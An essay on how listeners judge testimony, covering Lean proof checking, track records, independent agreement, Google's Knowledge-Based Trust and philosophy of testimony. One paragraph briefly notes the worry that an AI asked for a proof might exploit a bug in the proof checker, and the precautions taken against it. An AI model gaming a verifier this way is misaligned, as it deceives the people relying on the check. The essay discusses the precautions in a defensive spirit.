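The statement needs checking because small slips can change its meaning. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A dishonest author could also prove an easy theorem under a famous name. Alpöge could not have done this unnoticed, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis from the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem matched it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that a separately written checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

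*Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports that some people had worried an AI asked for a proof might instead exploit a bug in the program that checks it. Breitner had never seen an AI attempt this unless someone asked it to, but the communities still used several checkers by different programmers. For two of the checkers, a separate proof based on set theory shows that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert copy of Alpöge's proof, so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them. These precautions work whether or not the author is honest, so nobody had to find out whether the author was.

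Computer proof checking covers only what someone has formalised. OpenAI published 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed from the code that a computer had checked the whole paper would be wrong.

Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Xena describes an attempt to compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory and needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Most people therefore rely on testimony again, this time about the result of the check. A false report would be easy to expose, though, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

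A vacuum seller might say, "I've had mine at home for three years and it's never broken down." No test of the machine in the shop can show whether this is true, so the listener has to rely on the seller. The seller's competence is hardly in doubt, because people generally know whether their own vacuum cleaner has broken down. The main uncertainty is whether the seller is willing to tell the truth, which makes motives matter more here than for almost any other kind of claim.

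### Past accuracy

A listener who cannot check a claim today may be able to check others by the same speaker. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a predicted solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people cannot assess this prediction now, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. If a speaker's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a listener who knows no astronomy can conclude that the speaker has some special knowledge.

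A simple way to turn a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If a speaker has been right k times out of n, and every level of reliability seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next claim is true is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule uses no information about motives. Models did something similar when they learned to favour definitions from a source with a good record, though that source was only a string of random characters.

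For a speaker with no record, the rule gives an unhelpful 0.5. It is more dangerous with speakers who are honest until the stakes rise. Suppose a seller has given 50 accurate answers about bags and filters, which earn no commission, and now recommends a $900 machine, which does. The rule gives this recommendation a probability of 51/52, or 0.98. The seller has no record on claims that earn a commission, so if the listener counts only those, the probability falls back to 0.5.

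A listener can't work out from the arithmetic which past claims to count. The seller may have given all 50 answers on weekdays, but the record would still count on a Saturday. A listener who understands incentives knows to consider the commission and ignore the day. With records from hundreds of sellers, a listener could learn this from statistics alone, but a buyer dealing with one seller doesn't have those records. A seller who plans one big lie also has a good reason to build a perfect record first.

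Fricker (1994) points out in *Against Gullibility* that a generally trustworthy person may be unreliable about something they are emotionally involved in, while a notoriously inaccurate person can still usually tell us what they had for breakfast.

### Independent agreement

Buyers often look for a second opinion, and the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet showed how much many opinions can add. Suppose n reviewers, where n is odd, each judge correctly with probability p whether a vacuum cleaner is good, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is:

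P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every k larger than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from n. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. A large group of mediocre judges can therefore be very reliable, and the listener doesn't need to know why any of them wrote a review.

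The calculation fails if the reviewers share an incentive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manufacturer has paid all of them, in which case they will praise the machine whether it is good or bad. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. If s is the chance of payment, the probabilities that all n reviewers praise the machine are:

if it is good: s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

if it is bad: s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)ⁿ

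The table shows how likely the machine is to be good after unanimous praise, starting from even odds.

| Number of reviewers, all positive | Payment impossible | 10% chance that the manufacturer paid them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

If the manufacturer may have paid the reviewers, agreement among the first few is evidence that the machine is good, but as more reviewers agree, their agreement becomes almost no evidence at all. Ten honest reviewers of this quality would seldom all praise even a good machine, so a listener who hears ten out of ten praise it should put the chance that they were paid at about 97%. A few bad reviews would be reassuring, because they would rule out the possibility that the manufacturer had paid everyone.

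Goldman derives a more general condition for when a second opinion adds anything. With H for the claim, and X and Y for two people's belief in it, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the evidence from X alone. If Y is as likely to agree with X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They are as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru does alone. Even someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

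A listener who counts opinions needs some idea of whether they are independent, which depends only partly on the speakers' motives. Identical wording may show that one site copied another, whatever the copier's motive. But if a manufacturer pays ten reviewers who never read one another and write in their own words, their text may contain no sign of the connection. The listener would then need to know about the payments or find out later that the praise was wrong.

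### An algorithm that rates websites

Researchers at Google built a system that estimates reliability largely from agreement. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, start from a circular idea: a site is accurate if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if accurate sites state it. In outline, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Assume that every site has an accuracy of 0.8.
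2. For each question, such as Barack Obama's nationality, calculate the probability of each possible answer from the accuracy of the sites that give it.
3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the numbers settle.

The calculation assumes that a site with accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A and each of n false answers with probability (1 − A)/n. If A is 0.8 and n is 10, a site is 40 times as likely to give the true answer as any particular false one. An answer from four sites is therefore 40², or 1,600, times as likely to be true as an answer from two. Agreement is strong evidence because sites that make independent mistakes will rarely make the same one.

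The software that extracts facts from the pages introduces far more errors than the pages contain. To avoid attributing these errors to a site, the full system also estimates how reliable each extraction program is.

Dong and colleagues applied the system to 2.8 billion extracted facts and rated 119 million pages. They checked 100 sites that had scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. They also examined 15 gossip sites. Fourteen were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's measure of how other pages link to a site. But the system ranked all 15 in the bottom half for accuracy, without any information about why people publish gossip.

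Copying between sites is a serious weakness of this method. If ten more sites copied the false answer in the example above, 12 sites would give the false answer and four the true one, and the first round would favour the false answer by 40⁸ to 1. Later rounds would then raise the estimated accuracy of the sites that were wrong. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to detect copying among billions of sources.

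When the system started from facts in Freebase, a trusted database, instead of a uniform starting value of 0.8, its average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for scoring, which may exaggerate the improvement. Some knowledge from outside the sites should still help, because it gives the algorithm a basis for choosing between groups of sites that agree among themselves.

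The system is also poorly suited to judging sellers. It was designed for questions with a single right answer, and "Which product is the best value for money?" isn't one. It gives a site one score for everything, so a manufacturer that published thousands of correct facts about electric motors could earn a high score and still mislead people about its own vacuum cleaner. Trivial facts also count toward the score. Of the 100 high-scoring sites, 12 had too few non-trivial facts in the sample. One was a Hindi film site whose facts were mostly that its films are in Hindi.

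### Fit with what the listener already knows

A buyer who knows some physics can reject the claim that a vacuum cleaner runs for a week on two small batteries, no matter who makes the claim. This kind of check works best when a false claim is likely to conflict with many others. Xena discusses an extreme case from mathematics, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that apparently nobody has checked carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

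False claims about products rarely contradict what buyers already know. "The motor lasts ten years," for example, would seem plausible even if it were false. Skilled liars also choose falsehoods that fit known facts, and a manufacturer can supply supporting details such as matching test results, customer stories and an expert's comments. Krestnikov's small models similarly showed no preference for correct mathematics over a single false rule applied consistently.

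A true claim can also fail to cohere with what someone already believes. If advertising has convinced a buyer that a machine is excellent, an honest report that its motor is broken will conflict with that belief.

### Reasons to trust, or trust by default

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a listener needs before believing a speaker. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an encyclopedia article, calls the two main positions reductionism and non-reductionism. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe what people say unless there is a reason not to.

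Reductionism goes back to David Hume, who thought that we learn from experience how far to believe reports. On this view, the listener needs evidence of reliability, and motives are one possible source of it. A listener who has found that a shop's recommendations are usually right could trust the next one without any theory of why its staff tell the truth.

Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest version. She accepts that nobody can show from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, but argues that a listener can often find independent evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular claim. As a first approximation, she counts a speaker as trustworthy about P when, if they asserted P on this occasion, P would be true. This condition resembles Nozick's conditionals, but it describes the speaker instead of the listener. It doesn't mention motives, and the evidence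 for it could come from the speaker's record or from knowledge of their character and circumstances.

But Fricker's account also contains something close to the argument from motives. It excludes what Fricker calls a "barometer" approach, in which a listener correlates the sounds people make with the state of the world without treating those people as agents. The listener must also understand that speakers can assert false things. On this view, a language model that had learned only which words go with which facts would not gain knowledge from testimony, however accurate it was.

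This restriction concerns the kind of knowledge the listener has. Someone who uses a real barometer can track the weather, and a listener who used people as barometers could track the truth in Nozick's sense. Fricker doubts that correlations between what people say and what is true would cover much of a full human language. A system that can compare billions of sentences may find many more of these correlations than a person could, but those learned from honest speakers may fail when someone tries to deceive.

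The best-known defenders of default trust are Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some natural sense of when not to believe it. Coady argued that Hume's project is circular, because a listener usually needs Bill's reports to check Alice's, and somebody else's to check Bill's. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right, much like perception or memory. Burge's Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2018) states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, entitles a person to accept any intelligible claim presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge holds that this entitlement does not depend on evidence about how often people tell the truth.

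If these philosophers are right, a listener can begin trusting someone without representing their motives. But motives still matter when they give reason for doubt. A listener who cannot recognise a seller's commission as such a reason will go on trusting the seller. Some non-reductionists therefore require listeners to stay alert for reasons to doubt. Critics object that default trust is still too generous, since it would let someone believe an anonymous blogger merely because they had no particular reason for doubt. Fricker calls the principle "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

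In *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, Batoon discusses the further objection that lying is sometimes rational. One reply, with roots in Kant, is that it never is. Even if that were true, it would do little to reassure the buyer, because sellers may lie even when it is irrational.

Reductionism has the opposite problem of being too strict. Young children learn from their parents long before they could have evidence that their parents are reliable, and travellers reasonably believe strangers who give them directions. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) adds the empirical objection that people who monitor speakers for trustworthiness form beliefs no more reliably than people who trust blindly. This objection is serious if monitoring means watching for signs of lying, since people do little better than chance at that, but less serious if it means considering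 the speaker's situation. Michaelian is also less pessimistic about how people discover lies outside the laboratory.

### Choosing between experts

Default trust doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because nobody can believe both. Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts on a subject the novice doesn't understand, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
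- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the two experts by third parties, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually cannot judge whether the arguments are sound, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this sign of expertise with caution, because a skilled debater can look well informed without being so. Relying on other experts' opinions, or on the qualifications they grant, again raises the problem of independence. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence.

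Only one of Goldman's five sources of evidence is directly about motives, so his account does not require knowing them. But if one expert has a clear bias, the other has none, and the novice has no other evidence, Goldman says that the novice should trust the unbiased expert more.

Sponsors' interests can greatly affect what reports conclude. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports from studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those from studies sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have distorted their conclusions, but they may also have chosen to fund studies of drugs that already looked promising. In the second case, the favourable reports could be accurate.

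A novice can also often learn about a speaker's interests more easily than about the speaker's expertise. A reader who cannot follow a clinical trial can usually see who paid for it. However, Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to notice, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

### Three versions of the premise

The premise that judging claims requires some idea of the speaker's motives could mean that knowing the motives is always necessary, that it is useful, or that it is necessary only for claims the listener cannot check.

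Reliability can sometimes be judged without knowing motives. The Lean communities accepted a 17-million-line proof without judging its author, and Google's algorithm identified unreliable gossip sites from their factual claims. The GPT-6 models that Basta and colleagues tested could often identify users' correct claims without any sign of the users' motives. The argument that language models cannot track truth fails if it depends on the premise that judging reliability always requires knowing motives.

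Knowing a speaker's motives is clearly useful. In the earlier worked example, a listener who couldn't tell the friend from the seller trusted the friend too little and the seller too much. But the usefulness of motives isn't enough to support the argument's conclusion, because a listener who lacks this evidence will make more mistakes but may still be able to track truth.

Restricting the premise to claims that cannot be checked makes it much more plausible. How many claims it then covers depends on what counts as checking. Almost any claim can be checked by someone at some point, but many cannot be checked by the listener before they have to decide. The buyer, for example, could learn how long the motor lasts by waiting ten years, but has to decide sooner than that.

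Reliability is hardest to judge when a stranger describes a private event, with no track record, no other witness and nothing in the story that conflicts with what the listener knows. The seller who claims to have had the same machine at home for three years may be close to this case. None of the four alternatives helps the listener judge whether such a claim is true, so the listener can rely only on knowledge about people in the speaker's position.

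Even then, the listener may not need to represent the speaker's motive. They can discount the claim using only a rule of thumb, such as "salespeople often falsely claim to own what they sell."

Such rules of thumb work only as long as new cases resemble old ones. If a shop begins paying staff for five-star reviews instead of for sales, a listener who has only learned to distrust praise at the counter will trust the reviews. A listener who asks what the staff gain can see the problem without statistics about the new scheme. Representing motives is most useful when the situation is unfamiliar and the listener can neither check the claim nor find independent sources.

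The most defensible version of the premise is narrower than any of the three. When a listener cannot check a claim, has no record from comparable situations and has no reliable rule of thumb, they need some understanding of motives to treat honest and dishonest speakers differently. Without it, they could still believe everyone, as a principle of default trust allows, and would be right whenever the speaker was, but their discrimination, in the terms of signal detection theory, would be zero. A reader or a language model may be in almost exactly this position when judging an anonymous review of a new product on an unfamiliar site.

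### Rejecting true claims because of who makes them

A listener who pays attention to motives can give them too much weight or see motives that are not there. *Norms of Credibility* (2017) discusses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of a credibility deficit, in which a listener gives a speaker less credence than the evidence supports. Fricker is especially concerned with deficits that come from prejudice against a social group, such as racial or gender prejudice, because such prejudice can follow a person through work, education and the rest of their life.

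Prejudice of this kind can look like vigilance. A buyer who thinks people with a certain accent are always trying to cheat others will believe they have detected a motive. A commission is different because it would give almost anyone in the speaker's situation a reason to exaggerate, and the buyer can check whether it exists. Someone who infers a motive from group membership alone may have no such evidence. Language models can make a similar mistake, as when those in the NewsGuard study wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets.

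If a claim sounds unlikely, the listener already has a reason to doubt it. Elizabeth Fricker argues that the listener should not also trust the speaker less for making it, but should weigh the claim's likelihood and the speaker's trustworthiness separately. Otherwise they count the same evidence twice, and an honest person with surprising news has almost no chance of being believed.

The figures for cancer drugs show that a blanket rule against interested speakers could lead readers to reject many correct claims. If the non-profit studies were right, the companies studied equally good drugs, and all the unfavourable company reports were correct, then 62% of the companies' drugs deserved a favourable conclusion. Since 95% received one, about 65% of the favourable company reports were right. A reader who dismissed all the favourable reports would reject almost two correct conclusions for every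 wrong one.

Methods that ignore the speaker's identity can protect honest speakers as well as listeners. A proof checker gives the same result whether the author is a famous professor or an unknown amateur. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found 85 trustworthy sites among those with high accuracy scores. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5, so a reader who judged sites by prominence would have overlooked most of them.
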